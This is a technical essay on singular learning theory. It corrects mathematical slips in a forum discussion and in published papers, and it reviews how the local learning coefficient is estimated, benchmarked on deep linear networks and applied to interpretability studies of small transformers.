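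Erdil's conclusion that the origin is privileged still holds, although the area is not concentrated where he said it was. Each tenfold range of distance along a line, from √η up to 1, contributes the same area. As η shrinks, more of these ranges fit inside any fixed neighbourhood of the origin, so that neighbourhood's share of the area slowly approaches 100%. The commenter he was answering disputed other steps but did not object to the sum or the limit.

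### The exponent for flat directions

Elsewhere in the thread, Erdil offered a general rule. If the Hessian at a minimum has rank r in a model with d parameters, the loss is quadratic in r directions, and he took it to be cubic in general in the remaining d − r. The loss stays within a tolerance ε over a distance of about ε^(1/3) in a cubic direction, so the volume would scale as ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/3).

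The 3 in Erdil's rule should be a 4. Along a flat direction w, a leading term w³ is negative on one side of zero, so the loss would drop below its minimum there. The lowest-order term at a minimum must have an even power, and the next even power after w² is w⁴. For K = a⁴ + b⁴, which has two flat directions, λ is 1/2, but Erdil's rule gives 2/3. At ε = 10^(−12), the volume is therefore about 10^(−6) instead of 10^(−8).

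The slip probably came from a simplification he had just proposed, which was to pretend that the best parameters are exactly those where the gradient is zero. Cubic terms are normal at points with zero gradient, as with w³ at w = 0, but these points need not be minima.

Fourteen months later the same cubic term turned up in a more careful piece of work. In *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024), Lucius Bushnaq proved that

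r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound was already known. Bushnaq could not find the upper bound in the literature, and Murfet had not heard of it either. The first version of the post had a 3 in the denominator, until Dmitry Vaintrob, who also writes about how networks generalise, noticed that it could be a 4. The bound with a 3 is weaker but still true, whereas Erdil had used the 3 to estimate the exponent itself. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a Hessian of rank 900, changing the 3 to a 4 lowers the upper bound from about 483 to 475, and the lower bound is 450. With rank 100 the bounds are 50 and 275, so they are much less informative for very degenerate models.

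Bushnaq's proof rescales the quadratic directions by n^(1/2) and the flat ones by n^(1/4) in the Bayesian integral, then cites Watanabe's theorem for how that integral behaves. A commenter sketched an equally elementary proof of the lower bound. It uses the splitting lemma, a calculus result by which K can be written in suitable coordinates as a sum of r squares plus a function g of the flat directions alone. The learning coefficients of the two parts add, and the squares contribute r/2.

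The same lemma gives the upper bound directly from the volume definition. Since g has no terms below degree four, it is at most a constant times the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, so g stays below ε on a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/4). That adds at most (d − r)/4 to λ. So a new general inequality about λ needed no algebraic geometry apart from a citation.

Even with the 4, the rule gives only a bound, and using it as an estimate gives the wrong comparison for the crossing lines. At the origin, the Hessian of a²b² has rank 0, and the upper bound of 1/2 is exact. At (0, 1), the rank is 1 and the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4, but the lower bound is exact because the loss is constant along the line. Comparing the two upper bounds would suggest that the low-loss volume is larger near the origin by a power of ε, when it is larger only by a logarithmic factor.

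Cross terms can mislead in the same way. In Watanabe's three-parameter example, λ is 3/4 but the upper bound is 1, the same wrong value that simple scaling gave.

### What a geometer would have noticed

Computing an integral or a sum, or checking the sign of a cubic, is enough to expose every error so far. The thread's participants also caught an error themselves. A commenter claimed that the Hessian is not well defined where the lines cross, and Erdil replied that the theory assumes an analytic loss, so the Hessian must exist there. He gave the example x²y², whose Hessian at the origin is zero, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

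Training in geometry would have helped more with another of Erdil's arguments. He thought it obvious why volume concentrates near singular points. A singular point of a shape is one where the tangent space has a higher dimension than expected, so, he argued, there are more directions in which to move without changing the loss much. A commenter replied that this was hardly obvious when the effective dimension can be fractional.

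The commenter had a point, because the tangent space does not determine λ. The crossing lines xy = 0, the cusp x² = y³ and the sharper cusp x² = y⁵ all have a two-dimensional tangent space at the origin, whereas a smooth curve has a one-dimensional one. Yet if K is the square of the difference between the two sides of each equation, λ at the origin is 1/2 for the lines (the same as at a smooth point), 5/12 for the cusp and 7/20 for the sharper cusp. Each of the last two values follows from one line of scaling, so calculus can also refute the argument. A geometer has the advantage of already knowing such families of examples, and would think to try them.

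The participants also used the word "singular" in different senses. The commenter with the two-weight example noticed that Erdil meant points where the map from weights to functions has a degenerate derivative, while the commenter meant points where the set of best parameters isn't smooth. By the second definition (0, 1) is not singular, since the set is a straight line there. Carroll used another convention when discussing his series with a reader, Leon Lang. He called a case strictly singular whenever K is not a full-rank sum of squares near a minimum, which makes (0, 1) strictly singular. Lang found this "somewhat bad terminology", though perhaps justified from the perspective of algebraic geometry. A newcomer can look up the definitions, but must first know that there is more than one.

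### Whether the extra detail predicts anything

Erdil eventually agreed that the worst singularities dominate in the limit of infinite data, but he still objected, "I can't make any novel predictions about NNs with this knowledge". Because how a network generalises depends on the function it computes, he asked why anyone needs to know which of several equivalent weight settings it has reached.

The commenter with the two-weight example answered that training stops before it converges. If it stops at a = 0.01 and b = 1, the network multiplies its input by 0.01. If it stops with both weights at 0.01, the network multiplies its input by 0.0001, which is much closer to the correct value of zero. The argument is correct but modest. The commenter claimed only a rudimentary understanding of the theory and was not sure its proponents would give the same answer.

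Something Erdil himself noticed gives a better answer. In his discrete picture, each function has a fixed number of settings, so the odds between two functions with equal loss stay the same however much data arrives. In Watanabe's theory, the odds change with the number of samples, n. If the learning coefficients of two equally accurate regions differ by 1, going from 100 samples to 10,000 multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler region by 100. Erdil could reproduce this change by making his rounding finer as n grows, but then he would be using the volume definition of λ. Watanabe's theory therefore makes an additional prediction, which can be read off the free energy formula without geometry. Experiments must determine whether the prediction holds for trained networks.

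In one of two further arguments against relying on the continuous theory, Erdil suggested that if smoothness mattered, networks should have generalised worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, and they had not. This does not follow, because coarse rounding only sets a smallest meaningful tolerance, and the volume law can still hold above it.

His complaint about analytic functions is stronger. An analytic function can approximate a network's loss closely and still give the wrong λ, because closeness in value does not control behaviour at a singularity. For example, w⁴ and w⁴ + 0.001w² differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2. This matters less at ordinary sample sizes, where an experimenter would measure something near 1/4 for both functions. At tolerances well above 10^(−6), the volume for the second function scales almost exactly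 as it does for w⁴, and the extra term dominates only below that.

The commenter who had cited the 1990s raised the doubt that geometry does least to resolve. They could see why stochastic gradient descent would find broad basins, but saw no mechanism to draw it towards the special points where basins intersect. Erdil's account has the same gap, since it assumes that gradient descent settles into a distribution proportional to e^(−βL). When another commenter asked for the derivation, Erdil pointed to a standard result about a particle under uniform random noise and conceded that the noise in real training is hard to treat rigorously.

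He also tested the assumption by working out which learning rate would make training equivalent to one Bayesian update on all the data. He got about 2NB/D, where N is the number of parameters, B is the number of tokens per batch and D is the total number of tokens. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens in batches of half a million, this gives 50,000, but engineers use learning rates far below 1. Erdil called it "a pretty bad prediction" and concluded that his model probably lacked something important.

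Hennick and De Baerdemacker later addressed this part of the problem in *Almost Bayesian*. They model long training runs as diffusion through a porous material, which they describe using singular learning theory. In their analysis, degeneracies strongly affect the late stages of training. If the settings are reasonable and a local steady state exists, that state is a tempered posterior, one with the likelihood raised to a power, adjusted for how accessible each region is. This is the kind of mechanism the commenter had asked for, but because the result is local, it can't be used to predict which region a training run will reach.

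## Estimating the local learning coefficient and checking the estimates

For large networks, experimenters estimate λ by sampling parameters. Murfet told Filan that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about this working, because λ depends on the posterior, and he doubts that anyone will ever sample the posterior of a large network accurately. His colleague Susan Wei, a statistician, and his doctoral student Edmund Lau still tried an approximate sampler that needs little compute. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting estimator. Murfet calls LLC estimation the central tool of developmental interpretability.

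### One derivative of the free energy

The estimator follows from the free energy formula by one differentiation. Raise the likelihood to a power β, which physicists call an inverse temperature. The free energy becomes

Fₙ(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of nLₙ(w), so the derivative is E[nLₙ(w)], the average of nLₙ over the posterior at that β. The free energy formula, with nβ in place of n and only its two largest terms kept, says that Fₙ(β) is about nβLₙ(w*) + λ log(nβ), where w* is the chosen minimum. The derivative of that is nLₙ(w*) + λ/β. Setting the two derivatives equal gives

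λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)),

where the hat marks an estimate. The average covers only parameters near w*, so λ̂ estimates the local learning coefficient there. In practice, an experimenter shakes the weights, records how much the loss rises on average, and multiplies by nβ. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, a value that comes from Watanabe.

The formula gives the known answers in two examples where K replaces the training loss. For K = w², the posterior is Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average of K is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ is 1/2. For K = w⁴, integration by parts gives an average of 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ is 1/4.

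### The missing multiplicity

The derivation dropped the term in m. Restoring it and differentiating changes the estimate by about −(m − 1)/log(nβ), which shrinks so slowly as n grows that it matters at any realistic sample size.

The crossing lines K = a²b² on the unit square show how much. The product t = ab of two numbers chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 has density ln(1/t), so the integral to evaluate is

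∫₀¹ exp(−nβt²) ln(1/t) dt.

For large nβ this is proportional to (ln nβ + 1.96)/√(nβ), where 1.96 is Euler's constant plus 2 ln 2. Differentiating its logarithm gives

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(ln nβ + 1.96).

The true λ is 1/2, but the estimate is 0.39 at nβ = 10³, 0.44 at 10⁶ and 0.47 at 10¹². It reaches 0.49 only when nβ exceeds 10⁴². With a million samples and the standard β, nβ is about 72,000 and the estimate is 0.42, which is much closer to the cusp's learning coefficient of 5/12 than to 1/2.

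At the point (0, 1), where m is 1, the same procedure gives 0.50. A user who didn't know about multiplicity would conclude that the two points have different learning coefficients. The estimate is lower at the crossing because there is more low-loss volume near it, but the gap of 0.08 shrinks as n grows, so it isn't a difference in the coefficient of log n. Someone who had read the full free energy formula could avoid this mistake without knowing where the extra term comes from.

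### Which temperatures are allowed

While listing work for newcomers, Murfet remarked that few people can tell whether another β is allowed. He told Filan that people who know more mathematics could help by establishing "which things are sensible to do with these quantities".

The short derivation suggests that any β will do, because β drops out of the answer. A model with one parameter shows that this is wrong. Suppose the data are n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has to learn only the mean, w. This model is regular, so λ is 1/2. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal around the sample mean x̄ with variance 1/(nβ), and a few lines of algebra give

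λ̂ = 1/2 − βnx̄²/2.

Since nx̄² averages 1 over possible datasets, the estimate averages (1 − β)/2. This average is zero at β = 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and 0.46 at β = 1/log n with a million samples. The derivation does not show this because it drops the bounded terms before differentiating. One of those terms is −βnx̄²/2, and at β = 1 its derivative is on average as large as that of the λ term.

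*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates Watanabe's theorem that, for singular models, λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased if β = β₀/log n, for any positive constant β₀. A user may therefore double or halve the standard β, but the theorem does not cover a β fixed at 1. The proof for singular models requires resolution of singularities, but a user only needs to cite the theorem and check that β meets its condition.

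The remaining noise can be estimated from an expansion by Lau and colleagues, in which λ̂ differs from λ by √(λ/(2 log n)) times a random number whose spread does not grow with n. At a million samples, that factor is 0.13 for λ = 1/2, or about a quarter of λ. For λ = 10,000 it is 19, or 0.2% of λ, so this noise is less of a problem for large networks.

Even a permitted change in temperature can alter the estimate at finite n. For K = w⁴ + 0.001w², which behaves like w⁴ except at very small tolerances, the estimate is about 0.27 at nβ = 10⁴ and 0.49 at nβ = 10⁸. Estimates made at very different values of nβ are therefore not comparable.

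Experimenters also do not know w*, the minimum of the population loss. They substitute the weights that training found, so they use the same data to choose the weights and to estimate the coefficient. This helps in the normal example, where measuring from x̄ instead of 0 gives exactly 1/2 at every β. No theorem guarantees a similar benefit at a singular minimum, though Lau and colleagues saw no harm from the substitution in their tests.

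### Staying near the chosen point

The theory restricts the average to a small ball around w*. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian prior centred on w*, which pulls the sampler back towards its starting point with strength γ. They conjecture that this does not change the learning coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof to future work.

For K = cw², the pull changes the estimate from 1/2 to nβc/(2nβc + γ). With γ = 1 and nβ = 72,000, a direction with c = 1 contributes 0.50, but one with c = 10⁻⁶ contributes only 0.06. A very shallow direction therefore adds very little to the estimate, although it adds as much to the true λ as a steep one does.

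The theory also requires that no equally good parameter inside the ball be more degenerate than w*. If an experimenter starts on the smooth part of the cusp's curve, close to the tip, the average includes the tip, which violates this requirement, and the software gives no warning.

### Sampling by SGLD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, supplies the parameters for the average. It starts at w* and repeatedly adds

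Δw = (ε/2) [−nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise.

Here Lₘ is the loss on a random batch of m examples, ∇ is the gradient, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in every coordinate. The first term moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. One step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, whereas older samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step.

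The step size ε needs the most care. Consider a single quadratic direction, and let h be the second derivative of nβK along it. If we ignore the pull and the randomness of the batches, each step multiplies w by 1 − εh/2 and adds noise. The chain settles to a variance that makes λ̂ equal to 1/2 divided by 1 − εh/4. At εh = 1 the estimate is a third too high, and at εh = 4 the chain diverges. But if ε is set so that εh = 1 in a steep direction, a direction where h is a million times smaller reaches only about 5% of its proper contribution after 50,000 steps.

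Lau and colleagues report underestimates when ε is too small, and overestimates or numerical overflow when it is too large. They advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and in their tests they keep only the last tenth of the steps. To choose ε, they borrow a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, an exact relative of SGLD that accepts or rejects each step according to a computed probability. They recommend an ε that gives an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95.

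A low acceptance probability means large numerical errors, so a user whose acceptance probability falls below the range should reduce ε. Lau and colleagues mistakenly tell the user to increase ε, as do Furman and Lau (2024) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. The surrounding text in both papers makes the slip easy to spot for anyone who knows how such samplers work, and algebraic geometry would not help in spotting it.

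No existing theorem shows that SGLD samples these posteriors correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. They show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption fails for two or more layers. With the loss w⁴, for example, if w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), the gradient step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it began, and the next overshoot is larger. Murfet told Filan that it is "actually a mystery" why SGLD gives accurate learning coefficients even for deep linear networks.

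### Aoyagi's exact values

Without a convergence theorem, researchers have to test the estimator on models whose λ is already known. Statisticians had exact values for several families, including networks with one hidden layer, but not for deep networks of realistic size. Miki Aoyagi's 2024 theorem on deep linear networks filled part of that gap. These networks compute only what a single matrix could, but their sets of best parameters have complicated singularities.

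Suppose the layers have widths d₀, …, d_N and the target is a matrix of rank r. Let Δᵢ = dᵢ − r. Aoyagi's formula uses a subset of the layers, always the narrowest ones. If the subset has ℓ + 1 members, S is the sum of their Δ's and P is the sum of the products of all pairs, then

λ = ½[r(d₀ + d_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P,

where a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1) and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The subset must satisfy three conditions. Every Δ in it is smaller than every Δ outside it, S is at least ℓ times the largest Δ inside, and S is less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside.

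In the smallest interesting case, the network multiplies two 2×2 matrices, A and B, and the target is zero. All three widths are 2 and r is 0, so the subset contains every layer, with ℓ = 2, S = 6, P = 12 and a = 2. The formula gives λ = 0 + 0 − 36/8 + 6 = 3/2. A regular model with the same eight parameters would have λ = 4. A single 2×2 matrix computes the same functions with four parameters and has λ = 2, so adding parameters lowers the learning coefficient here.

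Linear algebra and calculus are enough for this case. If A has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂, then after a rotation the squared size of AB is s₁²|b₁|² + s₂²|b₂|², where b₁ and b₂ are the rows of the rotated B. For s₁ and s₂ above √ε, the volume of B for which this is below ε is proportional to (ε/s₁²)(ε/s₂²). The density of the singular values is proportional to s₁² − s₂². Integrating over the singular values gives a total volume proportional to ε^(3/2), most of it from matrices with s₂ around √ε and s₁ of ordinary size. Simple scaling gives the wrong exponent, 2, because K has degree four in eight variables. Aoyagi handled every depth and every choice of widths with an algebraic-geometric calculation.

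A user can take the formula from a published paper but has to copy it correctly. Lau and colleagues print it without defining the quantity a. Hitchcock and Hoogland define a, but their third condition uses the largest Δ outside the subset, while Lau and colleagues use the smallest. For widths 4, 4, 5 and 100 with target zero, Hitchcock and Hoogland's looser condition admits two subsets, one giving λ = 8 and the other λ = 7.

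Counting equations shows that λ cannot be 8. Requiring the first matrix to have rank 2 imposes four conditions, and requiring the second to vanish on the two-dimensional image of the first imposes ten more. The product is then zero, so near such a point K is at most a constant times a sum of 14 squares, and λ is at most 7. The error does not affect Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments, where all widths are equal and the subset contains every layer.

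### The test at a hundred million parameters

Furman and Lau compared λ̂ with Aoyagi's λ on randomly generated deep linear networks. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random lower rank, so that the networks differed in degeneracy. They then used each network to label a synthetic dataset, so the setting was realizable and w* was known.

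| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | SGLD steps | Samples | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

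They conclude that the estimator recovers the theoretical values at every size, even when training has to find the minimum first. They plot the relative errors but don't give a summary number. They tuned the step size once for each size class rather than for each network, so some chains diverged. The last row has fewer networks because of these failures and limited computing power.

They made two further checks that didn't need an exact λ. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD agreed with the slower Metropolis-adjusted sampler at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. This shows that small batches do little harm, although both samplers could share an error. They also rescaled adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which leaves its function and its λ unchanged. The estimate stayed the same, but only because they adjusted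 the step size for each group of weights by hand to undo the rescaling.

Furman and Lau acknowledge a weakness in their main comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the smallest local value over all best parameters, but they estimated the local value at a random best parameter, which can be larger. In the 2×2 example, the product is also zero when A = 0 and B is the identity. Near that point K behaves like a sum of four squares, so the local value is 2. A perfect sampler would therefore appear to be a third too high when compared with the global value of 3/2.

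### A sharper benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this weakness with a theorem by Simon Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. A change of basis between layers does not alter the local learning coefficient, and up to such changes a deep linear network is determined by the ranks of all products of consecutive layers. The exact local value at any best parameter can be computed from these ranks. The calculation requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems and becomes infeasible beyond roughly 10,000 parameters. For larger networks they used only the most degenerate parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the local value directly.

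Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. All five had an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range, and their estimates varied less. This fits the quadratic calculation above, in which a single step size is too large for steep directions and too small for shallow ones. They recommend RMSPropSGLD partly because users can easily notice when the step size is too large, since the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value λ can take.

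On the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare typical best parameters with the most degenerate ones, plain SGLD was accurate at the typical parameters but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated λ at typical parameters, which they can't explain. Relative changes in the estimates are trustworthy only if the bias stays roughly constant, and here it depends on how degenerate the point is. This complicates the common defence that relative changes can be trusted even if absolute values can't. If a network becomes more degenerate during training, for example, the estimates could exaggerate the drop in λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often pairs of estimates came out in the correct order, which is closer to what most experimenters need, and the adaptive samplers again did better on larger models.

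### What linear networks leave untested

In a deep linear network, λ is always half the number of independent conditions that define the set of best parameters near the point. In general, half that number is only an upper bound on λ, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note, citing Lehalleur and Rimányi. For example, K = w⁴ has one condition, w = 0, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. The cusp also has one condition, and its λ is 5/12. An estimator could therefore pass every deep linear test by counting directions correctly and still misjudge a direction in which the loss is flatter than quadratic. The benchmark is also a weak test of multiplicity, because when λ is in the thousands, a correction of (m − 1)/log(nβ) is too small to detect amid the scatter unless m is very large.

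Murfet told Filan that "we have basically no idea" how accurate the estimates are for language models. He thinks the absolute values are most likely wrong, but has more confidence in changes in them. Lau and colleagues write that their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, "cannot be calibrated". They compare only runs that differ in one setting, and find that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all go with lower estimates and better test accuracy. Estimates can still be checked against two bounds, since λ is never negative and never exceeds d/2. A negative estimate usually means that the chain has moved to a lower loss than it started from.

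Mathematicians have since derived further exact values for nonlinear models, though none for a deep network of useful size. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables, with an explicit bound on the number of steps. The algorithm could supply test cases that deep linear networks cannot, such as the cusp, but only with two parameters.

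*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for λ in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For 14 inputs, 10 hidden units and 7 outputs, it gives λ = 10 × (14 + 7 − 1)/2 = 100. The 1 is subtracted because each unit has 21 weights, but rescaling its input weights can be offset by rescaling its output weights. The model is barely singular, since λ is close to half the parameter count, which is 105. The formula assumes a generic solution, where the set of best parameters is smooth, so it too tests only whether a sampler counts directions correctly. Cullen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier closed formula for a nonlinear network, but Murfet had told Filan two years earlier that the values for tanh networks with one hidden layer were known.

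### Who supplied the geometry

The people who built and tested the estimator needed algebraic geometry at two points, and got it from others both times. Furman and Lau measured the estimator against Aoyagi's theorem, and her published formula is now used to calibrate a tool that many researchers apply to models she never studied. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed conversation with a geometer, Lehalleur, as well as a citation. They thank him "for patiently explaining" the results on local values, and credit his comments on an earlier version with leading to their treatment of the two kinds of parameter, which changed the design of the experiment.

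Under this arrangement, somebody must derive exact values for a new kind of network before the benchmark can include it. Furman and Lau say that the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown without substantial new mathematics, and Murfet told Filan in 2024 that he did not expect the necessary advances soon.

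## Experiments on language models

Murfet, Hoogland and their colleagues have used the estimator mostly on language models, and these papers are the best evidence that an experimenter can manage with the free energy formula. None of the experiments below required resolving a singularity, but they rely on other theory, some of which holds only under conditions that the experiments don't meet.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

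### Stages of training in a small transformer

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether changes in degeneracy during training coincide with changes in what a network computes. They trained a two-layer transformer, with eight attention heads per layer and about three million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC throughout training and lightly smoothed the curve. They then used its plateaus, where it briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into five stages, and looked for matching changes in the network.

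| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common runs of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads completed the induction circuit |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The team found no significant change |

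An induction circuit continues a repeated phrase. If "Prior Art" has appeared once in a document, the circuit predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. Other researchers had already described this circuit and ways to detect it, so the team could check the stages against measurements that do not use the LLC.

The paper uses three pieces of theory: the volume definition of λ, the estimator, and the free energy formula. The formula suggested that a plateau in the LLC curve might mark the time between two phase transitions, which the posterior goes through as n grows. But n is the number of samples, whereas Hoogland and colleagues plotted the LLC against training steps. No theorem connects the two, and they call the connection an analogy. The match between the plateaus and the heads is an observation, and it would hold even if the analogy were wrong.

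In LM3 the LLC fell, although the phase transitions used to motivate the method raise it. The formula allows a fall, since a lower λ at the same loss also lowers the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation as an open problem. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples, and its LLC fell over two long stages. They found that many weights in the last normalisation layer went to zero, which probably caused the fall by making the output insensitive to many other weights. The ReLU unit behaves in the same way when a is zero.

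The theory defines λ only at a minimum, which weights in the middle of training have not reached. The team relied on earlier tests of the estimator and on the stability of their estimates when the pull towards the starting weights was strong enough.

### Measuring one head at a time

The LLC of a whole network does not show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated it separately for each head of the same model. For the weight-refined LLC, they held all other weights fixed and measured how fast the low-loss volume of the head's own weights shrinks. For the data-refined LLC, they measured the loss on a different kind of text.

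The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. When the team grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, and two were induction heads. The rest had memorised common combinations of tokens, called multigrams. On ordinary text the two induction heads finished with nearly equal LLCs, but on code one head's LLC was clearly higher. The team predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by ablation, removing a head's output and seeing which predictions got worse. The affected predictions did involve more punctuation and special characters.

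To find a new circuit, Wang and colleagues measured the data-refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From around LM3, these values fell relative to those on ordinary text. The fall was especially large for the multigram heads in the first layer. This was surprising because ablations suggested that those heads dealt with multigrams throughout training. The team guessed that the heads had stopped predicting simple multigrams themselves and begun passing information to the second layer.

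They tested the guess on a second-layer head that predicts closing brackets. They replaced the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to that head. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training where they had guessed the change occurred. By the end of training, the effect on non-nested brackets was small. So the LLC helped them decide where to look, but most of the evidence for the circuit came from standard interpretability methods.

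A reader who knows only the definition of λ could mistakenly add up the heads' values, but calculus is enough to catch the mistake. If K = (u + v)², where u and v belong to different heads, each head has λ = 1/2 when the other is fixed. The two together also have λ = 1/2, rather than 1, because a change in u can cancel a change in v. Wang and colleagues compare the heads' values without adding them.

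The other mistake concerns the data-refined LLC, whose definition requires that no nearby weights have a lower loss on the new text. Weights trained on the Pile are unlikely to satisfy this on computer code, since further training on code would normally lower their loss. If the loss has a nonzero slope at the chosen point, the region where it changes by less than ε is a slab with thickness proportional to ε. The volume law would then give λ = 1 for every head, however complex. The numbers in the experiment therefore measure how the loss responds when the weights are disturbed, and are not learning coefficients in the strict sense. Evidence that they are useful has to come from the ablations.

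### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took their method from physics, where a magnet's susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes with an outside field. In their version, the posterior replaces the magnet and a small change in the data replaces the field.

Suppose a fraction h of the training data comes from a new distribution, such as legal text. The population loss becomes L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss of w on the new data minus its loss on the old. Let A(w) be any function of the weights, and let ⟨A⟩ₕ be its average over the posterior for the mixed data. The susceptibility of A is

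χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨A⟩ₕ/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

Baker and colleagues define the posterior with the population loss, so mixing in the new data multiplies its density by exp(−nβhΔL(w)) and rescales it. Therefore

⟨A⟩ₕ = ⟨A · exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩,

where the averages on the right use the original posterior. The quotient rule gives the derivative at h = 0 as −nβ⟨AΔL⟩ + nβ⟨A⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing by nβ,

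χ = −(⟨AΔL⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(A, ΔL).

The proof in the paper's appendix uses the same steps. An experimenter can therefore estimate the response to new data without training on it, by sampling weights near the trained ones and checking whether A and ΔL vary together.

The formula holds in a one-parameter case. Let the old loss be w² and the new one (w − 1)², so that ΔL = 1 − 2w, and let A = w. The posterior variance of w is 1/(2nβ), so χ = 1/(nβ). The mixed loss is (w − h)² plus a constant, so the average of w is h, and its derivative with respect to h, divided by nβ, is also 1/(nβ).

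Neither the formula nor the proof depends on singular learning theory. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) traces a version of the result to Gustafson's 1996 paper on Bayesian statistics.

Degeneracy does affect how large a change in the data can be before the derivative stops predicting its effect. Suppose that nβ is 10,000 and the new data change the loss by hΔL = −hw. If the old loss is w², the average of w is exactly h/2 for every h. If the old loss is w⁴, the derivative of the average at h = 0 is about 34, so a linear prediction at h = 0.1 puts the average at 3.4. The true average is about 0.29, because the minimum of w⁴ − hw is at the cube root of h/4. Extrapolating from a very degenerate minimum can therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

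Baker and colleagues applied the method to the same three-million-parameter model. For each head, A is the excess loss when only that head's weights vary, and they changed the data by giving slightly more weight to one token in its context. This gives each token one susceptibility per head. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their text sources and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. In all four training runs they examined, the second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads.

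That pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The leading pattern accounts for 95% and 99% and is nearly the same for every head. Baker and colleagues link it to how the model divides text into words, but part of it may come from their estimator. They compute ⟨ΔL⟩ from samples in which all the network's weights vary, and the other averages from samples in which only one head varies. This gives every head a multiple of the same list of token values, which would look like a shared pattern. One can see this from the formula they implement, again without geometry.

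They say sampling quality is their main limitation and that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". Cost is a smaller obstacle, at about $5,000 for one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

### Grouping tokens by their susceptibilities

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, asked how many such patterns a somewhat larger model contains. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a public model with 14 million parameters. They removed the pattern common to all tokens, then grouped the tokens by what remained, using an algorithm that looks for sets of points with many links to each other and few to points outside.

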